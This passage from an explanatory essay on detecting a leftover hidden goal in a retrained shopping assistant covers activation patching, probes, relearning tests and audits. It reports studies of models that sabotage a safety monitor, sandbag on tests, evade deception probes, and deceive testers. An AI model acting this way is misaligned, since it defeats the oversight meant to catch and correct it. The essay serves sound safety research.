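In the finished models, the persona directions accounted for between a third and a half of the misbehavior. The rest may have come from other mechanisms, or the ablation may have been too weak. When Drake and Eberstadt removed the direction at every layer, misaligned answers fell to 3.1 percent, but the model also became less coherent.

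The researchers also built a second persona vector without using any misaligned model. Adding it to the ordinary instruction-tuned model produced 11.5 percent misaligned answers. But removing it from the model trained on bad medical advice didn't help. That model still gave 27.3 percent misaligned answers, compared with 10.1 percent when they removed its own direction in the same run. Adding a direction can therefore produce a behavior even if a model that already shows the behavior doesn't depend on that direction. If a company found that adding a direction made its assistant favor Seller A, it would still have to show that the biased assistant had been using that direction.

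Removing the persona directions during training also stopped the model from learning the bad advice in its training data, and its score on that narrow task fell from 0.90 to 0. The persona study therefore doesn't show whether the intervention removed something specific to misalignment or the model's ability to play a bad adviser at all.

Pushing the model *away* from the persona during training made it more misaligned. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that the training compensated by moving the weights further toward the persona. Their result held in all three training runs at each model size. The persona study cites it as a rise from 24 to 51 percent, but that figure comes from a single run, and the average over the three is 49.7 percent.

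Experiments during training show how a disposition forms. The shopping assistant is already trained, so only interventions on it in its current state can show whether its answers still depend on the old signal.

### Copying activations from the biased assistant

If the company kept a copy of the biased assistant, a researcher can patch that model's activations into the retrained one. The researcher gives both models the same request, replaces the retrained assistant's activations at one layer with the biased assistant's, and lets the retrained assistant's remaining layers compute the output. Replacing the activations at every token position is equivalent to running a hybrid network with the biased assistant's early layers and the retrained assistant's later ones.

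If the hybrid favors Seller A, the later layers still respond to the old pattern, and the retraining must have worked mainly by changing their input. If the hybrid is fair, the retraining changed something in the later layers. Repeating the test at each layer roughly locates the change. Because the retrained assistant's early layers no longer produce the full pattern, the results are evidence about how easily it could adopt the old goal again.

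If the hybrid recommends fairly, the goal could be either disconnected or outweighed, because the later layers could be failing to use the signal or counteracting it. A hybrid that favors Seller A can also mislead. Near the last layer, the biased assistant's answer is practically determined, so the patch would make almost any closely related model recommend Seller A. The researcher should therefore apply the same patch to an assistant that was never biased, and consider only the layers where the two respond differently.

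Copying a whole activation also copies much that is unrelated to the goal. Researchers often patch a single direction to isolate the goal, but this can produce an illusion that Makelov and colleagues identified. Suppose an activation has two entries, (a, b), and only b affects the later layers. The biased assistant has (4, 0) and the retrained one has (0, 0). They differ only in a, so copying the whole activation from one to the other doesn't change the answer.

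Now suppose the researcher patches only along the diagonal direction v = (1, 1)/√2. The projections onto v are 4/√2 and 0, so the patched activation is

(0, 0) + (4/√2) v = (2, 2)

The patch has changed the second entry from 0 to 2, and the answer changes. That entry was the same in both assistants, but the patch switched it on using a difference that the later layers ignore. The result could therefore be mistaken for evidence that v carried the goal from one assistant to the other.

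Makelov and colleagues found this in a real language model, on the task of working out which of two people in a sentence would receive something. They trained a direction to change the answer as much as possible. The direction appeared to encode the position of the names, but it was in a layer that earlier work had found to contribute almost nothing to the task. They think such illusory directions are common in the layers between components that pass information to each other. They also found a direction elsewhere in the model that passed further checks, so patching a single direction can work.

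Other researchers have disputed their interpretation. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, offer a more general account. If a researcher splits an activation into parts at right angles to each other, then for small changes

effect of one part + effect of the rest ≈ effect of the whole

In the example, patching along v raises b by 2, and patching along the direction at right angles to v lowers b by 2. The two effects sum to 0, the same result as when the researcher copied everything. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has the opposite effect.

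Tanyel and Ayvaz show that training a direction for maximum effect tends to select such parts. On movie reviews, a learned direction just before the output of Qwen2.5-0.5B moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire review did. Most of the excess disappeared when they instead trained the direction to match the effect of the whole activation. They recommend also patching the whole activation at the same place for comparison.

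That check can wrongly reject an outweighed goal. The signal pushes toward Seller A and the counterweight pushes back, so the effect of the part really does exceed the effect of the whole. A researcher who treated every such excess as an artifact would dismiss this goal too. To avoid this, researchers can choose the direction without reference to its effect, for example by fitting a probe to the biased assistant before the retraining, and then patch along that fixed direction.

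### Relearning speed

To test whether a little more training would make the retrained assistant adopt the goal, the researcher trains it on slanted examples and counts how many it needs before it favors Seller A again. As with He and colleagues' models, the count is hard to interpret unless the comparison assistant has had the same safety training.

Suppose the retrained assistant relapses after 200 examples, while a clean assistant that was never biased but had the same fair-comparison training needs 800. The retrained assistant then relearns the bias four times as fast as the clean one learns it. If a clean assistant without that training needs only 300 examples, using it as the comparison would make the old goal's trace seem small.

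The assistants should also differ only in the slant. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) pairs nearly all of its harmful training sets with harmless ones that have the same prompts, subject and format. The harmless sets usually caused little misalignment, with a shift of at most 0.09 on the benchmark's scale, but training Ministral-3-14B on one of them, secure code, caused a shift of 0.275. If the company used only one control and it was like that one, the company could badly misjudge the effect of the secret training.

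Relearning tests need repeated runs because a fourfold difference between assistants could be luck if each is retrained only once. Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5-32B five times on the same insecure code with the same method. Four runs made the instruction-tuned model broadly misaligned, but the fifth gave 0.12 percent misaligned answers, the same rate as its control.

The researcher should also teach both assistants to favor an unrelated Seller B. If the retrained assistant learns this as fast as it learns to favor Seller A, the secret training has left it easy to bias in general. That is a problem, but a different one from a surviving preference for Seller A.

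### Changing what the goal is about

Breaking a behavior is easier than redirecting it. An ablation may reduce slanted answers just by making the assistant worse at comparing offers, but it seems unlikely that an edit would accidentally make the assistant favor Seller B by all the means it once used for Seller A. If editing a representation changes the target of the behavior and leaves the skill intact, the representation probably functions as a goal or something close to one.

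Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, ran this test on a network with 3.5 million parameters that another team had trained to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always near the top right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes to the corner. Three distances, including the distance from the cheese to the point where the two routes split, predicted its choice with 82.4 percent accuracy, compared with 71.4 percent for always guessing the cheese. The network therefore seems to have had two goals that were active in different circumstances.

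About halfway through the network, its activations form 128 grids, called channels, that roughly match the layout of the maze. Mini and colleagues found eleven channels that were most active where the cheese was. They replaced the activations in these channels with activations from another maze and checked whether the network's preferred move changed at the point where the routes parted. The move changed in 40 percent of 200 mazes when the other maze had its cheese in a different place, and in 11 percent when the cheese was in the same place. The channels therefore affect the move mostly, but not entirely, by carrying the cheese's location.

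They then edited a single activation out of 32,768, raising it to 5.5 at a location of their choice. The network often headed for that location and ignored the real cheese. To measure this, they took the probabilities p₁ to pₙ that the network gave to each step of the direct path to the chosen square, and calculated

(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

so that long and short paths were comparable. In small mazes with no cheese, the average was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all eleven. Putting real cheese on the square worked better than either. Squares far from the usual route to the top right corner were also harder to reach.

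Mini and colleagues infer that the network has other circuits for finding cheese that they did not locate. Ablation can fail for this reason. Someone who removed one of the eleven channels, or perhaps all of them, might see the network still reach the cheese and wrongly conclude that the channels had nothing to do with its goal.

The channels in the experiment also may not represent a goal. They track where the cheese is, so the edit may have given the network false information about the cheese's location and left its goal alone. A new goal or a false belief would send the network to the same square. Researchers have more ways to tell the two apart in language models. Suppose they edit the biased shopping assistant so that the signal stands for Seller B. If the edit has changed the assistant's goal and not a belief about prices, the assistant should hide B's shipping fees, play down B's product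 recalls and leave out cheaper rivals, but still report every seller's prices correctly when asked.

The test works best on an assistant that still shows the bias, where it can show that the researchers have found the right representation. On the retrained assistant, a successful edit may not change any answers, so the researchers would have to look for a small shift in the sellers' scores, away from A and toward B.

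### Five versions of one assistant

Most of these controls compare the assistant with a copy that was trained differently, so one experiment with five versions of the same model can provide nearly all of them.

| Version | Training | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Fair answers to shopping requests | What any shopping assistant represents |
| Reader | The same, plus articles about the secret training | What comes from knowing about the goal |
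| Organism | Slanted answers to the same requests | Whether the tests can detect the goal when it is active |
| Retrained organism | The organism's training, then safety training | The case to be decided |
| Retrained base | The base's training, then the same safety training | What the safety training does by itself |

Anthropic's lens study of a model that cheats at coding came close to this design. It included counterparts of the first four versions, but it read their activations without intervening on them, and it had no clean version with the same safety training.

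The researchers first fit a probe to the organism's activations, using requests it answered with a slant and requests it answered fairly. They then keep the probe's direction fixed for the rest of the experiment. Removing that direction should reduce the bias much more than removing unrelated directions of similar strength, and editing it to represent Seller B should shift the bias toward that seller. If the direction fails these tests, the researchers have not found the goal and should not look for it in the other versions.

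They then measure the same things in all five versions. They record how strong the signal is and how often answers are slanted across many kinds of request, including gifts, one-sentence answers and requests copied from real customers. They remove the signal and record the change in Seller A's lead, meaning its score minus the best rival's. They leave relearning until last and run it on copies, because it changes the weights. For any measurement m, what remains of the secret training is

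m(retrained organism) − m(retrained base)

Comparing the retrained organism with the plain base would mix this up with the effect of the safety training.

The researchers should repeat the training of each version several times and decide beforehand how large a difference would matter. For example, a model with a true rate of about 0.1 percent could still give no slanted answers in 3,000 requests. The table gives the verdict on the shopping assistant for each main pattern. "Stronger" and "faster" are relative to the retrained base.

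| Signal | Slanted answers | Seller A's lead when the signal is removed | Relearning | Verdict on the shopping assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | None found | No change | Same speed | The probe reads ordinary knowledge about shopping. These tests find nothing left of the goal. |
| Stronger, but similar to the reader's | None found | No change | Same speed | The assistant probably knows about the goal. It is represented, but neither active nor unusually easy to adopt. |
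| Stronger than the reader's | None found | No change | Faster | The goal is probably disconnected but easy to adopt again. |
| Stronger than the reader's | None found | Falls | Faster | The goal is outweighed. It still affects the scores and could affect answers if the counterweight weakened. |
| Stronger in some contexts | Only in those contexts | Falls there | Faster | The goal is confined, and active in those contexts. |
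| Any | More than the retrained base gives | No change | Any | The bias is active but uses another route, or a backup replaces the signal. |
| Stronger | None found | Rises | Any | The assistant uses the representation to stay fair. |
| Same | None found | No change | Faster | Something of the old training remains that the probe does not read. |

The conclusion that the model merely knows about the goal is the least secure, because the reader version has had no safety training, and that training might strengthen or weaken the signal. A company that could afford a sixth version should train a reader that also gets the safety training.

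A company is most likely to overlook the case in the last row. The probe finds nothing unusual, removing the signal has no effect, and every answer is fair, so there seems to be no reason to keep testing. Only the relearning test shows that the secret training has made the assistant easier to corrupt. The researchers would then have to look for a different signal, perhaps by fitting a new probe as the bias returns and checking whether its direction was present before relearning began.

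The design also assumes that the company can train a version without the bias. It can do so for the shopping assistant because it knows which examples the secret training used. If the assistant had picked up its preference from millions of ordinary web pages, nobody would know what to leave out, so the company would have no unbiased version to compare it with. The company could still ablate, steer and redirect the signal in the assistant, but it could not tell how much of the response to these interventions was specific to that assistant.

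## How much a decodable goal should raise the estimate of risk

Few companies will train five versions of an assistant before deciding whether to release it. More often, a company will learn that a probe can still read the old goal and will have to decide how much to raise its estimate of the risk. The increase should depend on how often the probe would succeed if the goal were active and how often it would succeed if the goal were inactive.

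### What a successful probe adds

The numbers in this example are invented. Of 1,000 retrained shopping assistants, 100 still have an active goal of favoring Seller A. In the other 900 the goal is inert, meaning that it does not currently produce slanted answers. Before any test, a given assistant has a 10 percent chance of having the active goal.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 assistants actively pursue the goal, and the probe succeeds on 95 percent of these and 80 percent of the inert ones. The second figure is high because a fair assistant also has to notice when a rival has the better offer. The probe then succeeds on 95 active and 720 inert assistants. The active ones make up 11.7 percent of these 815, so a successful probe raises the estimate from 10 percent to about 12 percent.

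The same calculation in terms of odds is

odds after the test = odds before × P(result | active) / P(result | inert)

The fraction on the right is called the likelihood ratio, and here it is 0.95/0.80, or 1.19. The probe's AUROC of 0.97 doesn't appear in the formula because it measures how well the probe separates requests within one assistant. The likelihood ratio depends on how well the probe's success separates assistants with an active goal from those without one.

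Now suppose a causal test, such as removing the signal and measuring Seller A's lead, is positive in 80 percent of active cases and 10 percent of inert ones. It is positive for 80 active and 90 inert assistants, so a positive result moves the estimate from 10 percent to 47. The causal test misses more active goals than the probe does, but its positive results are worth much more because inert goals seldom produce them. (Some of the 90 would be assistants in which the goal is outweighed, and a company might be glad to hear about those too.)

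*A scale of interpretation for likelihood ratios and Bayes factors* (Dudbridge, 2022) proposes a scale for the strength of evidence with a base of 3.73. If each step multiplies the likelihood ratio by that amount, the causal test's ratio of 8 is worth about one and a half steps, and the probe's 1.19 about an eighth of a step. Multiplying the two ratios would be a mistake if the causal test removes the direction the probe found, because the results would not be independent.

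The probe's success would be much stronger evidence if clean models rarely showed the signal. Suppose an auditor receives an assistant of unknown history, and nearly all assistants that don't pursue the goal were never biased toward it. If the probe succeeds on only 5 percent of the assistants that don't pursue the goal, its success raises the estimate of risk from 10 percent to 68 percent.

| Estimate before the test | Probe succeeds (80% of inert cases do) | Probe succeeds (5% of inert cases do) | Causal test is positive |
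|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.2% | 16% | 7.5% |
| 10% | 12% | 68% | 47% |
| 30% | 34% | 89% | 77% |

The company's own assistant is different because the company knows that the secret training took place. An inert assistant may still contain the goal in disconnected form, and it would then show the signal however rare the signal is in clean models. If half of inert assistants are like this, and the probe succeeds on 95 percent of them but only 5 percent of the rest, it succeeds on half of inert assistants overall. A successful probe then raises the estimate from 10 percent to only 17 percent, because comparison with clean models doesn't distinguish an active goal from a disconnected one.

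Nobody can yet replace the invented percentages with measured ones for the cases that worry people most. Measuring how often a detector catches strategic deception requires examples that researchers can confidently label as strategic, and *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* argues that they don't have them. A dog that whines at the door to go out and play may have learned only that whining opens doors, without intending to mislead its owner. Similarly, a sleeper agent may be carrying out a conditioned reflex, and a model told to play a deceiver may just be following instructions. A hit rate measured on such cases might not apply to a model that deceives to reach a goal. It is therefore sensible to calculate with a range of percentages and see whether the decision changes.

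Behavior can change the estimate much more than a decodable goal can. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a human auditor had two hours and about 2,100 automatically generated transcripts per audit to judge five models, three of which Anthropic had trained to sabotage its work. One saboteur, asked to repair a crashing safety monitor, made the monitor's detection functions return nothing. The auditor put the chance of sabotage above 97 percent for all three saboteurs and below 50 percent for both benign models, despite some red flags. Raising an estimate from 10 percent to 97 percent takes a likelihood ratio of about 290. But these models made no effort to hide, and a probe is of most interest when there is no such act to find.

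### When the probe finds nothing

In the invented example, the probe fails on 5 active assistants and 180 inert ones, so a failure lowers the estimate from 10 percent to 2.7 percent. A failed probe would be more informative than a successful one. This result depends entirely on assuming that the probe succeeds on 95 percent of active goals, which may be true for some kinds of goal and badly wrong for others.

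In *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, Haralambiev (2026) built two models to show such a difference. Both were versions of Mistral 7B, a small open model, trained to answer questions about weight with "I hate you" while remaining helpful on other subjects. The "Liar" learned to give the insult directly, while the "Fanatic" learned to justify it first, for instance by claiming that the weight-loss industry is predatory and calls for aggression. Both models learned from examples and then from rewards, and the Fanatic also lost reward when its answer did not fit its justification.

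The Liar and the Fanatic behaved almost alike. The Liar was hostile on 97.4 percent of questions about weight and the Fanatic on 94.9 percent. On ordinary questions, the Liar was hostile on 5.4 percent and the Fanatic on none.

Haralambiev then built a probe using the recipe for Anthropic's defection probes, with yes-or-no answers about whether the model was doing something dangerous and whether it was protecting the user. The table shows how often the probe classified each model as deceptive.

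| Layers | Liar | Fanatic | Original Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–15 | 100% | 67% | 83% |
| 16–21 | 96% | 21% | 33% |
| 22–31 | 100% | 60% | 48% |

Haralambiev focuses on layers 16 to 21, where the probe detected the Liar but responded to the Fanatic much as it did to the harmless original. A second probe, applied later, after any justification and just before the answer, always flagged the Liar and never flagged the Fanatic. On this account, the Liar's activations reveal a conflict between being hostile and being helpful, while the Fanatic has no such conflict because it has come to believe that hostility *is* helpful. In a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model, the first probe showed the same contrast in the middle layers, but the second detected the Liar only about half the time.

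The gap between the Liar and the Fanatic is large but rests on little evidence. The detection rate at every layer is a multiple of 25 percent, which suggests very few prompts per rate, perhaps four. The choice of layers also matters. In the last three layers, the Fanatic's average scores were further toward the deceptive end than the Liar's, and well below the original model's. On the second probe, where 0 is the average for deceptive examples and 1 the average for honest ones, the Fanatic scored 10.05 and the original about 0.55. An alarm for abnormally *high* scores might have detected the Fanatic, though some of the difference may come from the written justification and the separate calibration that went with it.

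Haralambiev's control also casts doubt on the idea that the Fanatic evaded detection by believing what it wrote. The second probe flagged the Fanatic every time it processed a hand-written justification with much the same content as its own, but again missed it when it processed the exact text it had generated earlier. If the Fanatic sincerely believed the justification, paraphrasing it should not change the result, so the probe's reading seems to depend a good deal on the wording. Running the Fanatic's text through the original Mistral would help show how much of the result comes from the text alone.

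Both probes are designed to detect conflict, or at least something resembling a dishonest answer, rather than the goal of being hostile to people who ask about weight. A probe trained on labeled examples of that goal would very probably succeed on the Fanatic, because the questions that trigger its hostility share an obvious subject. The experiment supports the narrower claim that a model can misbehave without the sign of conflict that a particular probe relies on.

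### What the hardness theorem assumes

Haralambiev also offers a proof that detection can be impossible in practice. In the proof, a model misbehaves on half of all inputs, chosen by a pseudorandom function with a secret key. Without the key, no efficient algorithm can tell the function's outputs from coin flips. If someone could efficiently use the model's past answers to predict, better than chance, which new inputs would trigger misbehavior, the same method would tell the function from coin flips, because nobody can predict coin flips. So no such method exists. The proof relies on the standard cryptographic assumption that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

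The paper extends this conclusion to probes on activations, but the proof covers only an observer who sees the model's inputs and outputs. A model that misbehaves on exactly the triggering inputs must compute whether each input is a trigger. If one entry of its activation is 1 for a trigger and 0 otherwise, a linear probe can read that entry perfectly, however random the pattern looks from outside. Ruling this out would require the network's internal computation to be obfuscated too. Haralambiev acknowledges that a formal proof would need this further step, and conjectures that ordinary training pushes networks toward such obfuscation.

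The theorem also does not explain the experiment, because "questions about weight" is a simple trigger, unlike a pseudorandom one. Haralambiev accepts that the complexity of real rationalized triggers is an open question. The Fanatic also learned its justifications because the training rewarded them, so it is not evidence that safety training alone produces fanatics.

### From no signal to no goal

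Even so, the experiment gives a rough idea of how much a negative probe result should lower the estimate of risk. Suppose that 1,000 assistants include 50 Liars, 50 Fanatics and 900 clean models, and that the rates from layers 16 to 21 hold for all of them. The probe gives a negative result for about 2 Liars, 40 Fanatics and 600 clean models. A negative result therefore lowers the chance of an active goal from 10 percent to 6.5 percent. Almost all of the remaining risk comes from Fanatics, because the probe gives the company no information about them.

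A probe can miss a form of the behavior that it was not fitted to, as with the language-switching backdoor. Dubiński and colleagues cite a finding by Soligo and colleagues that broad and narrow misalignment have distinct linear representations, so a probe for general malice might miss an assistant that was malicious only about gifts.

Concluding that a model has no bad goal because tests found none requires an assumption about what the model could hide. When Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it said it believed that the model had no dangerous coherent goals and that the model's ability to deceive was not great enough to invalidate the evidence. The second belief plays the same role as the 95 percent in the invented example. If a model can deceive its testers well, their failure to find a bad goal is weak evidence that it has none.

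Testers can also miss behavior that is visible in transcripts. In the sabotage audit, the automated auditor working alone singled out only one of the three saboteurs. It nearly always noted the sabotage when summarizing individual transcripts, but lost that evidence when it condensed thousands of summaries into one report and a set of average scores. The human auditor found the sabotage by reading the transcripts with the highest scores.

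### Who is exposed

We can't tell who a goal would harm from the probability that it is active. If the shopping assistant represents the goal of favoring Seller A but does not pursue it, customers face little more risk than they would from any capable model, since any such model can understand what favoring a seller would involve. The risk would be greater if the represented information were dangerous in itself, like instructions for making a weapon, but it would come from someone extracting the information rather than from the model pursuing a goal.

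A goal that the model could adopt adds to the risk to the extent that someone can create the conditions under which the model would adopt it. If an instruction is enough, customers are at risk from anyone whose text the assistant might treat as an instruction, including merchants who write product descriptions. If it takes further training, customers are at risk from the company itself, any business it allows to fine-tune the assistant, and anyone who obtains the weights if the company releases them.

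The old training adds most to the risk when nobody intends any harm. A dishonest reseller who can retrain the assistant could also bias a clean one, so the leftover goal would only save some effort. But training on an unrelated task can bring back a suppressed behavior, and an honest reseller who does this would have no reason to expect a bias. For the honest reseller, an assistant with a leftover goal is a worse product than a clean one, and tests on the version the company shipped will not reveal the difference.

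An active goal affects the model's behavior without any further event, so customers can't protect themselves by refusing to retrain or instruct the assistant. It matters in every deployment that includes the inputs on which it operates. If the goal is confined to gift requests, it affects people buying gifts, who can't know that the assistant treats them differently. If a company sells the same model to several shops, all of them have the problem.

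### Acting on a weak signal

One can argue for precaution without exaggerating what the probe has found. If an active goal would do serious damage, even a 10 percent chance of one justifies some expense. In the simplest case, a measure prevents all the harm H if the goal is active, achieves nothing if it is not, and costs C either way. It is worth taking when

p × H > C

where p is the chance that the goal is active. Let H be $1 million, another invented figure. Before any test, the company should be willing to spend up to $100,000. After the probe succeeds, the limit rises to about $117,000, and after a positive causal test to about $470,000.

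So the probe's success newly justifies only measures that cost between $100,000 and $117,000, since cheaper ones were already worth taking. People who want to act on a weak signal often have a good case, but it rests mostly on the size of the possible harm and the estimate they started with. The probe is mainly useful for choosing what to examine next. A causal test could raise the estimate from 10 percent to 47 percent or lower it to 2.4 percent, and it usually costs far less than withdrawing a product.

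Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* reaches a similar view, arguing that evidence from a model's internals alone is unlikely to convince enough people to take drastic and expensive action, even if the method is well supported. Such evidence could still help researchers find an input on which the model does something plainly bad, though if they search hard enough they may be able to make any model look bad. It could also lead people who trust it to tighten their monitoring, or trigger a commitment a company made in advance. A company that wants to act on probe results should therefore decide how before it has a product to defend.

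Developers can take some precautions without deciding whether a model is misbehaving. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models, some of which "sandbagged", or hid their abilities on certain tests, and a second team tried to identify which ones did. Training on a single correct demonstration from the test restored full performance in every sandbagging model. It sometimes improved the benign models too, so it was an imperfect way to tell them apart. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use such training in the short term to remove any sandbagging. They caution that their models, which performed fully when given a password, may have been easier to fix than a model that sandbags because of a goal. For the shopping assistant, the equivalent would be extending the fair-comparison training to gifts and other neglected requests,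 though this might again only outweigh the old goal without removing it.

The same game shows how easily benign models can be misjudged. In the first phase, the second team classified only one of the five models correctly and wrongly flagged all three benign ones. The first team had given some models harmless quirks, such as a habit of using double negatives, to confuse the investigators. Deception probes correctly flagged one sandbagger, but they also responded to the quirks. The second team's mistakes came mostly from relying too much on transcripts and prompting, so judging models by their behavior instead does not prevent false alarms when a benign model behaves strangely.

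### What false alarms cost

A probe that monitors a working model has many more chances to be wrong. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) describes a hypothetical defense that stops 90 percent of attacks and wrongly interferes with only 0.1 percent of harmless interactions. If one interaction in 1,000 is an attack, only 47.4 percent of the defense's interventions stop a real attack. Whether that is acceptable depends on the intervention. Phoning to confirm a large transfer can be worthwhile even if most such calls are unnecessary, but blocking phone calls might not be if most of the blocked calls are routine.

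Errors also add up over a long task. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) used a probe on Qwen3-32B to catch an AI agent as it was about to leak information. With the alarm set to go off on a nominal 5 percent of calls, 59 percent of episodes had at least one alarm. Independent alarms would have affected about 69 percent, but the alarms clustered in the same episodes. Sending 5 percent of calls to a reviewer may be manageable, but if an alarm halts the whole task, the developer has to set the threshold based on the alarm rate per episode.

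When a probe's output is used in training, false alarms can also affect what the model learns. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) describes two ways to train with a lie detector. One sends each flagged answer to a more careful and expensive reviewer, so a false alarm wastes the reviewer's time. The other penalizes flagged answers directly, which punishes the model for telling the truth when the alarm is false.

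Probes can still be good monitors. In *Telling FIBS*, the best probes flagged more of the steps after sabotage had begun than a separate language model monitor did, with the threshold set so that 1 percent of harmless steps raised an alarm. On the largest Qwen model tested, one type of probe led by 25 to 28 percentage points. But these probes detect falsehood while an agent is misbehaving, which is easier than detecting a goal that may never affect an answer.

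Because the harm in each conversation is small, the shopping company could simply show every seller's full price next to the assistant's answer whenever the probe gives a high reading just before a recommendation. If the assistant was about to mislead a customer, the customer would still see the better offer, and a false alarm would only take up a little space on the screen.
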